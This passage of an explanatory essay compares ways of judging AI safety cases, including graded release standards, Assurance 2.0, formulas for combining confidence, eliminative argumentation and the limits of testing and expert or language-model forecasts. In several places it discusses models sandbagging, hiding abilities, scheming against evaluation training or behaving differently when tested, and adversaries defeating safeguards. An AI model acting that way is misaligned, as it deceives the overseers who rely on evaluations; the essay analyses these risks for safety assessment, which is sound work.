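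Under the formula, missing evidence affects the decision by lowering P. The formula does not include values for P or R2, and there is a separate dispute about whether anyone can estimate them reliably for rare AI harms.

### Finding the largest doubt and limiting the release

A graded assessment can show a developer which gap to close first. Barrett and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which a company has to shut down a dangerous model within seven days. They put confidence at 48% that the company would detect a new kind of attack in time, 81% that it would then update the safety case, and 56% that it would then take the model offline. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each step depends on the one before, so overall confidence is the product of the three figures, about 22%. Perfecting the update procedure would raise this only to 27%, while raising detection to 81% would raise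 it to 37%. A pass-or-fail rule that required high confidence in all three steps would reject the case without ranking the steps.

The ranking is not always this clear. Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors in their models contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

A developer can also restrict the release instead of improving the evidence. In the example above, full release required 99.91% confidence because the risk was one in 100 if the argument was wrong. If a smaller release with close monitoring cut that risk to one in 1,000, the required confidence would fall to 99.1%. At one in 10,000, it would be about 91%. The developer could then release the model in stages, adding users as the evidence improved.

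Clymer and colleagues describe some of the procedures this would need. A safety case would cover a fixed period of deployment, and the developer would need a new assessment to deploy for longer. Auditors would keep checking whether the argument held, and would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

If the developer in the earlier cyber case offers the model only to vetted security professionals, the missing trials on human novices matter much less, because novices cannot use it. The developer must now show that accounts will not leak and that nobody will steal the model, but those claims may be easier to support. An all-or-nothing rule could allow this restricted release only if the rule already included a separate list of requirements for such releases.

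Staged release has limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. A first month without incidents among 1,000 users is weak evidence about a harm that one user in a million would cause. Restricting customers' access also does not help if the danger comes from the company's own use of the model.

Finally, a graded standard allows a reviewer to count the harm of not releasing a system, which a rule about missing items leaves out. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and holding it back may leave those flaws open to attackers. In an emergency, such as an imminent war, a government might accept a 5% chance that a system is dangerous. Under the release formula, accepting that risk would be reasonable only if the loss were less than 19 times the benefit.

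This is also the easiest part of the standard to abuse. A company can always claim that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway, so holding back gains nothing. If every company reasons this way, they will all release their models. A reviewer should therefore demand evidence for both claimed benefits and claimed safety, and should not let the developer alone decide how much the benefits count.

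### The analogy with aircraft and reactors

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that safety cases for aircraft and reactors are a misleading model for AI. Safety engineers mostly deal with very complicated systems made of parts they understand, and their difficulty is managing the complexity. An AI system's overall design may be fairly simple, but its main component is a model that nobody understands well. The most serious risks also come from people or AI systems that may be trying to defeat the safeguards. Methods exist for writing safety cases that account for such adversaries, but Shlegeris considers them experimental.

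The objection is serious for anyone who borrows the nuclear calculations. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks independently, both miss one attack in 10,000. But an attacker, unlike a failing generator, can search for a method that defeats both safeguards and then use it every time. Failure rates measured on ordinary attempts would be a poor guide to how often that attacker succeeds.

Analysts can account for adversaries to some extent. The ransomware model describes human attackers, and its inputs are estimates of the chance that each step succeeds given success at the one before. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues propose assuming that some users and models pursue the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, then looks for that strategy and tries to carry it out. The resulting evidence concerns the worst attack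 the team could find, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether a real adversary could find a worse one. A reviewer can still hold that doubt to a greater or lesser degree.

Shlegeris's objection therefore counts more against copying the nuclear method than against weighing evidence by degree. It also counts against copying aviation's fixed lists, since an adversary can look for whatever a list omits. Supporters of safety cases can also reply that the difference between AI and aircraft is itself alarming. If developers cannot yet show that a powerful AI system is about as safe as society expects an aircraft to be, that may be a reason to wait until they can.

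### Whether numbers invite rationalisation

Critics of grading fear that a company wanting to release a model will adjust the numbers until the release is allowed. The Challenger disaster shows that managers can misuse numerical estimates in this way. Supporters reply that people who avoid numbers still make the same judgements, but without stating them precisely, which makes them harder to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Planners had said it had a "fair chance" of success, but decision-makers understood the phrase differently.

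Murray and colleagues make a similar point about AI. A prediction that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly" fits almost any outcome. But if an analyst predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, others can see that something in the model was wrong. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, having secretly falsified three along with the reasons for them. The expert disputed all three. The test involved only one expert and a familiar kind of crime, so it is weak evidence about how well reviewers would do with harms that have never happened.

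When researchers state a judgement as a number, critics can replace it and recalculate the result. In the ransomware model, someone who thinks the researchers were wrong to choose 200 attacks a year can substitute 350, their estimate from historical data, and the yearly damage rises from $102 million to about $179 million. Nobody could do that if the report gave the risk only as "moderate". But if a company publishes only its final probability, or shows the calculation only to its own staff, outsiders can challenge that number no more easily than the word "moderate".

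## The view that an argument must be sound before it is scored

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and reviewing safety cases in which reviewers must find the argument sound before anyone calculates how much confidence it deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because existing methods were often slow and costly, many people thought they slowed innovation, and machine learning systems posed new challenges. They called for more rigour, especially in the steps that make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Both came from conventional safety engineering. Bloomfield had assessed software for the protection system of a British nuclear reactor, and Rushby had helped build tools for proving mathematically that software meets its specification.

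A review has three stages. Reviewers first check that the evidence and subclaims establish the top-level claim, then search for defeaters and resolve each one. They may assign probabilities only after that, and they can skip this stage if they don't need a number. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report on confidence gives the first two stages in both orders. The order matters little, because reviewers recheck the logic whenever they find a new defeater.

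### Checking the logic

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for every step of a safety case to be deductive, so that the subclaims and side condition together guarantee the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only suggest that claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger.

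In the cyber case, some side conditions must hold for a low score in the hacking exercises to guarantee that the model could not help a novice. One is that the model was not sandbagging. A developer using Assurance 2.0 would have to state every such condition, which would make the step from the score to the conclusion deductive. The conditions would still be open to doubt, but each would be an explicit claim that needs support.

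Aviation gives some reason to examine side conditions most closely. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers wrongly concluded that its software met the requirements. The accidents came from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

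Evidence needs a different check, since no test result logically guarantees a claim about the world. Reviewers first separate what someone measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found more in the fuselage than in the engines. All of these planes had survived, so the counts showed where a plane could be hit and still return. They did not show that the fuselage needed armour, although they seemed to. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places with no holes.

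Reviewers then judge the weight of the evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, one measure is

weight = log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]

Evidence has zero weight if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In an example with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and faulty software passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the software is correct is 99.5%, but their figures imply that it was already above 98% before the tests. When the engineers also check that the specification is testable, faulty software passes only 13% of the time, so a pass has much more weight. In the cyber case, a low hacking score has little weight if a model that was hiding its abilities would have scored just as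 low.

### Which doubts may remain

When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. They stay unsupported until someone has investigated the defeater. The developer may refute it, change the system or the argument to remove the problem, or accept it as a residual doubt. An unsupported claim may still be true. Even if a subclaim turns out to be false, the developer loses the argument for safety, but this does not show that the system is dangerous.

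Reviewers may stop when the argument is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty, because known doubts can remain if they could not alter the decision, but it is still very demanding. A reviewer of the cyber case would have to be confident, for instance, that nobody will discover a way of prompting the model that doubles its score. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. This is hard for an AI developer to satisfy when it faces kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined.

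Their method sorts residual doubts into four classes. For each doubt, the developer considers how likely it is that accepting the doubt was a mistake and how bad the consequences could be, then compares that risk with a threshold for concern.

| Class | Size of the risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold | Remove or reduce it; the case cannot pass with it |
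| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep it only while controlling the number and the total risk |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | Keep the group |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Keep them |

When a software analysis tool cannot settle whether a piece of code is safe, for example, a person has to check it and may make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten such checks might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Warnings about programming style could be negligible however many there are.

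Suppose again that the developer of the cyber case has not run the trials with human novices. If it plans to release the model to everyone, the doubt left by the missing trials is probably significant, and the developer has to run them or find other evidence that resolves it. If only vetted professionals will have access, the doubt could be minor. So the missing trials do not automatically defeat the case, although they would under an all-or-nothing standard. But the developer cannot make up for a significant doubt with excellent evidence about something else.

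Barrett and colleagues suspect that reviewers of advanced AI will also need a category for "contextual doubt", which arises outside the system and beyond the developer's control. For example, a rival's new model might supply skills that the developer's system lacks. They suggest monitoring after deployment as one way to manage such doubts. A threshold for concern is difficult to apply in advance, since the developer cannot know how much the system's surroundings will change.

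### Combining confidence

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. They think numbers can still help a developer compare two arguments, find weak parts of an argument, or decide how much evidence a less dangerous system needs. Reviewers estimate confidence in the lowest claims from the evidence and then work upwards step by step.

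The correct calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The table applies the formulas from the 2025 report to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, so their doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Formula | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All the subclaims are necessary and nobody knows how they are related |
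| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All are necessary and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Each depends on the ones before it |
| Weighted average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | Each covers a separate share of the risk |
| Maximum | Largest of the three | 0.9 | They support the same claim and overlap completely |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 | They support the same claim independently |

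The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a 150-fold difference, although the three starting figures are the same. A reviewer who misjudges how the subclaims are related can therefore make a much larger error than one who misjudges the strength of the evidence.

Adding the doubts about each subclaim gives the worst case, in which no two subclaims fail together. If the sum is more than 1, confidence is zero. Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim is less pessimistic because it allows for several subclaims failing at once.

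In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two formulas for general use. Both give very low confidence in the top-level claim of a large argument, regardless of its content. Both also give a higher score when a developer leaves out parts of the argument, as did the earlier model that multiplied confidence across hazards. Checking soundness first prevents developers from raising the score this way, because the shortened argument would no longer establish its conclusion.

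In a conditional chain, each figure after the first is the confidence in a subclaim if all the previous ones are true. In the table, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true. The earlier example of shutting down a dangerous model within seven days has this form, because staff cannot respond to an attack that nobody has detected. The chain gave about 22% confidence in that example, whereas the sum of doubts would give zero.

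The weighted average is for an argument that divides the risk into separate parts. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards. They attribute 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in these parts, the result is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

If the reviewer is 99% confident that the three parts are separate and cover everything, overall confidence is 89.6%.

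This formula is correct if only one of the situations will occur and the weights are the chances of each, but wrong if the developer claims that the system can cope with all of them. Suppose that 80% of the risk comes from conventional attacks, and that the reviewer is again 95% sure about those and 60% sure about novel ones. The weighted average is 88%, but confidence in the top-level claim cannot exceed 60%. The average is the wrong choice for a model with millions of users, because it will probably face both kinds of attack.

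### When two kinds of evidence support one claim

The product of doubts is the only formula in the table that can give more confidence than the best subclaim does. To illustrate it, Bloomfield and Rushby use the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. Engineers test the program, which gives 95% confidence. They also use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and this gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim is in doubt only where both have failed:

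1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 99.5%

This result depends on the side condition that the methods are different enough to fail independently. If the reviewer is only 90% confident of that, the report multiplies again:

0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 89.5%

The answer is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which cannot be right if independence is the only thing in doubt. Even if static analysis repeated everything the tests had covered and added nothing, the tests would still give 95%, as the "maximum" row of the table shows. A better estimate is

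0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% ≈ 99%

Multiplying by confidence in a side condition is correct when its failure would make all the evidence worthless, so reviewers need to ask what evidence would remain if the condition were false. In the cyber case, hacking exercises and trials with novices might both support the claim that the model gives little help to attackers. If the two overlap, the better one still counts. But if the model was concealing its ability in both, neither counts, so the reviewer should multiply by confidence that it was not.

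Errors about independence matter most when the evidence is weak. With two subclaims at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could range from 49%, if the subclaims overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all.

### How the method deals with hidden gaps

In the NASA counterexamples, strong evidence about many hazards hid a serious gap in the evidence about one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would not score such a case. The reviewers would not accept the badly supported subclaim as true, so every claim above it would lose its support and the review would stop until the developer fixed the problem. They would also treat contrary evidence, such as records showing that a hazard is out of control, as a defeater and resolve it before scoring. Bloomfield and Rushby think the older techniques went wrong because people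 used one calculation to decide both whether an argument was sound and how strong it was.

The reply answers the examples as Graydon and Holloway wrote them. Whoever gave the faulty proof a score of 0.05 already knew it was nearly worthless, and a reviewer with that knowledge would reject the subclaim. But this protection comes entirely from human judgement in the earlier stages, so the weighted average in Assurance 2.0 can still hide a gap that reviewers let through.

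The method does better on incomplete lists of hazards. With one technique from the NASA study, confidence that a system was safe barely changed when confidence in the list of hazards fell sharply. Assurance 2.0 treats the completeness of the list as a side condition and multiplies by the confidence that it holds. If reviewers are 90% confident that the engineers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confident that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%. As confidence in the list approaches zero, so does the result, although reviewers should have rejected the argument long before then.

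Graydon and Holloway's objection that redrawing the boundaries between hazards changes the score also applies to the weighted average. If two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, their average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that smaller subclaims would deserve less confidence. If a developer split one set of tests into ten, each part would be weaker evidence than the whole. This is a good answer when the evidence is divided, but it is less convincing when someone divides a broad hazard into ten narrow ones and has a separate proof for each, because every proof may be as strong as the original.

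### The threshold for calling a claim true

The first stage, which is supposed to be pass-or-fail, includes a graded judgement. A reviewer has to decide whether each claim is true, but the evidence only makes it more or less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby say that someone might accept a claim when its probability, given the evidence, exceeds some threshold. They prefer to judge the weight of the evidence as well, but that also needs a threshold. For less dangerous systems, they would lower some of these thresholds to save money.

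They do not say how high t should be, and readers cannot infer it from their examples. A claim with 0.01% confidence should obviously fail. But they also calculate overall confidence from subclaims at 80%, and from the 48% claim that a company would detect a new attack in time. A reviewer could hardly have accepted the 48% claim, since it is more likely to be false than true. The calculation makes sense as an illustration of the formula, but a real case with that figure should not have reached the scoring stage.

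Setting t at a level that sounds high is not enough in a large argument. If a conclusion needs 20 independent subclaims and a reviewer accepts each at 95%, the chance that all are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent subclaims, and a reviewer gives each a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is about 36%. At 99% each, the chance is about 82%, and the reviewer would need about 99.95% for each subclaim to reach 99% for the conclusion. An argument can therefore pass every individual check even though its conclusion is probably false. Scoring can catch this only with a suitable formula. In the first case, the average would be 95%, while the product would be about 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer use the product or the sum of doubts as the main calculation, but they still recommend both as warning signs.

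The soundness-first standard still differs from the graded one. Under Assurance 2.0, each claim must pass its own threshold, and extra evidence for one claim cannot make up for too little evidence for another. *Affirmative safety* similarly sets a separate limit for each category of risk. Readers of that proposal can see the limits, whereas readers of an Assurance 2.0 case may see only that reviewers judged a claim to be true. A company under commercial pressure could lower its standard for "true" without changing any published number. Reviewers could guard against this by stating the threshold for each claim before they see the evidence.

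### Whether a case for an AI model could pass

To justify the confidence that Assurance 2.0 demands, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider that level of understanding infeasible for machine learning. Most evidence about an AI model is its behaviour on a sample of inputs. Inferring from this how the model will behave on all other inputs is an inductive step, because the conclusion could be false even if the sample is accurate.

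Testing is much less informative when engineers don't understand the system. Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing. With no other information, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. To show by testing alone that an airliner's critical software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about a billion hours of tests, or 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators can approve aircraft sooner because they already have strong reasons to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults. If engineers are 95% confident before testing that it contains none, n hours without failure make another 10n hours likely. They can then put a few aircraft into service and use the growing record to justify flying more aircraft for longer.

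An AI developer can also release a model in stages, but usually lacks the understanding that makes each stage informative. In that case, a month without incidents is a reason to expect roughly another incident-free month, and only if users and attackers keep behaving the same way.

The developer could try to make the argument deductive by claiming less. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and none succeeds. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such attempts would succeed. This follows deductively if future attempts resemble the tested ones, but that assumption is probably false because a determined attacker will look for attempts that do not resemble them. The rewritten argument still does not pass the soundness test, but it is clearer than the original because the assumption the developer cannot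 support is now explicit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would rather assure the whole system than the model, and they urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Engineers would surround the model with simpler components, called guards, that they understand. In a nuclear plant, for example, a protection system can keep pressure and temperature within set limits without detailed information about the core. Similarly, when an AI model controls a machine, a conventional program could block any command outside a safe range. The reviewer could then accept the safety claim without trusting the model.

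This solution suits the cyber case badly. The guard would have to recognise whether a piece of code will help an attacker or a defender, and the same code often helps both. No simple program can make that distinction, so developers use another AI model as the guard and then have to justify trusting it. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the AI safety frameworks they examined did not mention guards and relied on weak checks and on adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

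A strict reviewer would therefore probably reject any current case for the general release of a highly capable model. Some of the method's wording is more permissive. The 2020 paper allows inductive steps where strictly necessary and lets developers mark a gap with a placeholder while the work is unfinished. Later versions let a developer treat a missing part of an argument as a residual doubt if its risk is low enough. But for a model that might help to attack a power grid, the developer would have to show that doubt about its untested behaviour carries little risk, which is almost the same as showing that the model is safe.

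Supporters of the method can accept this result and say that such models are not ready for release, as some supporters of the all-or-nothing standard do. Assurance 2.0 is less useful to those who want to choose between imperfect options, since it provides no score for a case that fails the first stage. Reviewers could still compare two unsound cases by their lists of unresolved defeaters. One case might have a single gap that a month of trials could close, while the other depends on a method that nobody has invented.

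### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, proposed a way to report progress on an unfinished case without using ordinary probability. A developer lists every defeater anyone can think of, and if the evidence has eliminated i of the n defeaters, confidence is i/n. The idea comes from Francis Bacon, who held that people gain confidence in a hypothesis by eliminating reasons to doubt it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it into a system of "Baconian probability".

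Their example is a small program made of four blocks of instructions. The developer claims that no block contains an error so bad that it would show up every time the block ran. One test runs three of the blocks successfully. Goodenough and colleagues identify eight defeaters:

- Four concern the claim itself, since any of the blocks could contain such an error. The test eliminates three.
- One concerns the inference from successful runs to the absence of errors. A short proof eliminates it.
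- Three concern the evidence. The method of judging whether the test succeeded may be wrong, the results may come from a different version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The developer has eliminated none of these.

The score is 4/8, which means that the developer has eliminated four of the eight reasons for doubt. It can't be shortened to 1/2 or read as 50%, because that would lose these counts. A score of 0/8 would mean that the developer had not yet eliminated any doubts, and would not suggest that the claim was false.

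Goodenough and colleagues argue that ordinary probability conceals this kind of progress. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the program is already 99.6% likely to be free of them before any testing, and the successful test raises this only to 99.9%. Counted over the four blocks, confidence rises from 0/4 to 3/4. Similarly, an AI company may start out almost certain that its model is harmless and then present the same certainty as the result of its evaluations. The count shows how much the evaluations contributed. But someone deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how likely it is to be dangerous. Goodenough and colleagues propose putting the probability into the claim, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then counting the reasons to doubt that claim.

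The count has serious weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the paper. Every defeater counts equally, however likely or important it is. A developer who eliminates 96 trivial doubts and leaves four grave ones would score 96/100. Finding a new reason for doubt lowers a score of 4/8 to 4/9, so the method penalises a thorough search. The score also depends on how the developer writes the argument. The test covers one of the small program's two paths, so an argument about paths would score 1/2 while the argument about blocks scores 3/4, even though the same test leaves one doubt in each case. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different arguments.

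Their own example has a further problem, because it counts three blocks as free of errors on the grounds that the test succeeded, while leaving open the possibility that someone judged the test wrongly. If so, the developer has not eliminated those three defeaters. Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would avoid this mistake, because an open doubt about the test would leave every claim that depends on the test unsupported. An AI safety case would have the same problem if it counted twenty dangerous abilities as ruled out by evaluations and listed "the model may have underperformed on purpose" as the one remaining doubt, for a score of 20/21.

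The list of open doubts is more useful than the fraction because the developer can use it to decide what to investigate next, and a reviewer can see whether the remaining doubts are trivial or serious. Engineers have used a later version of the approach, eliminative argumentation, on real systems, including the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Assurance 2.0 includes it as an option, in which a developer starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute that claim.

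## Whether anyone can supply reliable probabilities for rare AI harms

Under a graded standard, a reviewer compares a probability with a limit, so the decision can be no better than the probability. Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophes because there is no series of them to count. A developer who wants a probability has to estimate it from smaller claims, tests or expert judgement.

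### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried to build a probability estimate from smaller claims, using the part of the cyber case about shutting a model down within seven days of a novel attack. That part has seven components: a time limit for each of three activities, a side condition about the evidence for each limit (for example, that a successful shutdown drill resembled a real emergency), and the condition that the activities follow one another without delay.

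They then asked how sure a reviewer would have to be of each component to have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If the components are independent, all of them are necessary, and each has probability p, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

Adding up the doubts instead gives almost the same figure. The reviewer's doubt about each component can therefore be no more than about one in 140, including the claim that executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day. A case with ten times as many components would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such levels by judgement, and add that even 95% confidence overall may be too low for a system that could do grave harm.

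They caution that the result holds only for arguments in which the claims are independent and must all be true. A developer might do better with several different arguments for the same claim, or with a more modest claim. It is also doubtful that the claims are independent here, since the same staff and budget may support all three activities. If the doubts overlapped completely, so that the components were either all true or all false, 95% for each would be enough. The required figure is thus between 95% and 99.3%, and to narrow it down the reviewer would have to estimate how far the doubts overlap.

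### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available to supply probabilities, so they used language models. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers had stayed steady counted for more in the final figure.

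To validate the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All had opened after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the study. The panel had a better calibration score than the website's users, even though the users could draw on more than six months of extra news.

Good calibration is weaker support than it seems, because it does not show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used the Brier score, which also penalises uninformative forecasts like these. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0,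 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.1352, while ten expert forecasters who answered some of the same questions scored 0.0225. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) suggests that AI forecasters may soon outperform people. It describes a system that searches for evidence, combines several runs and corrects the model's habitual errors.

Better models would not solve the other problem, which is that some of these probabilities can never be checked against an outcome. Barrett and colleagues asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber case. For seven of them, the panel put the chance that the doubt was justified between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to defeat the extra training evaluators use to bring out its abilities. The answers varied little over ten repeated runs, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Barrett and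 colleagues count this reproducibility as an advantage, and it lets an outsider check that the developer did not invent the figure, but repeated runs of one model also repeat its mistakes. A Metaculus question can be scored because it has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. One of the defeaters, which the panel put at 69%, was that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and nobody could ever establish whether that figure was right.

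Researchers have since compared such panels with human experts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found it promising that some simulated experts gave estimates close to those of real ones. They also noted that the available forecasting benchmarks did not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and tended to be too high. Even close agreement with human experts is reassuring only if the experts' own estimates are accurate.

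### What testing alone can show

Tests give a probability that does not depend on anyone's opinion, at least under certain assumptions. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

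After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million requires 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need over 50% more trials to support the same claim. By the same calculation, a company would need about 410 successful drills in a row to support the 99.3% figure for its shutdown procedure.

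The bound applies to each trial, not to the total harm. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. Aviation's limits are strict for this reason. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

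Engineers cannot test aircraft software for long enough to confirm that it fails as rarely as required, even by running many copies at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives as its main example software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

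Engineers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than one in 1,000 after several fixes. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

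Littlewood and Strigini also derived the earlier result that a failure-free run, with no other information, gives only an even chance of another run as long. A stronger conclusion needs prior reasons for confidence, and they looked for these in the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

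(n + 1) / (n + 2)

On this basis, an AI company that had released five models without disaster could be about 86% sure that the sixth would also avoid one. To reach 99.3%, it would need about 140 safe releases, all similar enough to the next one to count as evidence about it.

AI evaluators have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of short automated tests at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests of ordinary software practical, but that doubt about the means of judging the results had then become the limit. If an automated grader misses half of a model's harmful answers, 3,000 clean trials support an upper bound of only one in 500 on the rate of such answers. More trials will not help if the grader misses a whole category of harm.

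The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy in AI testing. An evaluator might collect 3,000 trials by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, this is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about one in ten. Real users will also send requests that no tester thought of, and attackers will search for requests that work, so the pattern of use will change in response to the model's weaknesses. After release, someone may connect the model to better tools than the evaluators had. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use tests under one pattern of use to predict a program's reliability under another.

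### Asking experts to translate test scores into risk

Researchers have asked experts to turn AI test scores into risk estimates, because even a perfectly measured score doesn't give the risk by itself. Some of the researchers who built the ransomware model had first run a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They described a gang that has tricked its way into a large company and now has to create and install malware, and told cybersecurity experts that the gang would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

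The experts then saw five tasks from the Cybench hacking test in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if it had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task to give an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

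The researchers invited twenty experts, seven of whom answered all the questions, and discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood. On average, the experts put the gang's chances at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. OpenAI's Astra could presumably solve all five tasks, so the pilot gives the same wide range for Astra as for any stronger model.

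The two groups disagreed sharply on the fourth task, where three experts in one group settled on 55% to 60% and both remaining experts in the other settled on 33%. The published answers show that discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25, mainly because one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues with higher estimates. Agreement within a group was therefore a poor sign of accuracy, which is also a reason not to stop a panel of language models as soon as its members agree.

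The high group thought that most gangs lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The low group thought that tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of real malware. Murray and colleagues point out that another hundred exercises would not settle this disagreement. They recommend trials that directly measure how much a model helps people, which is the kind of evidence the cyber case lacked.

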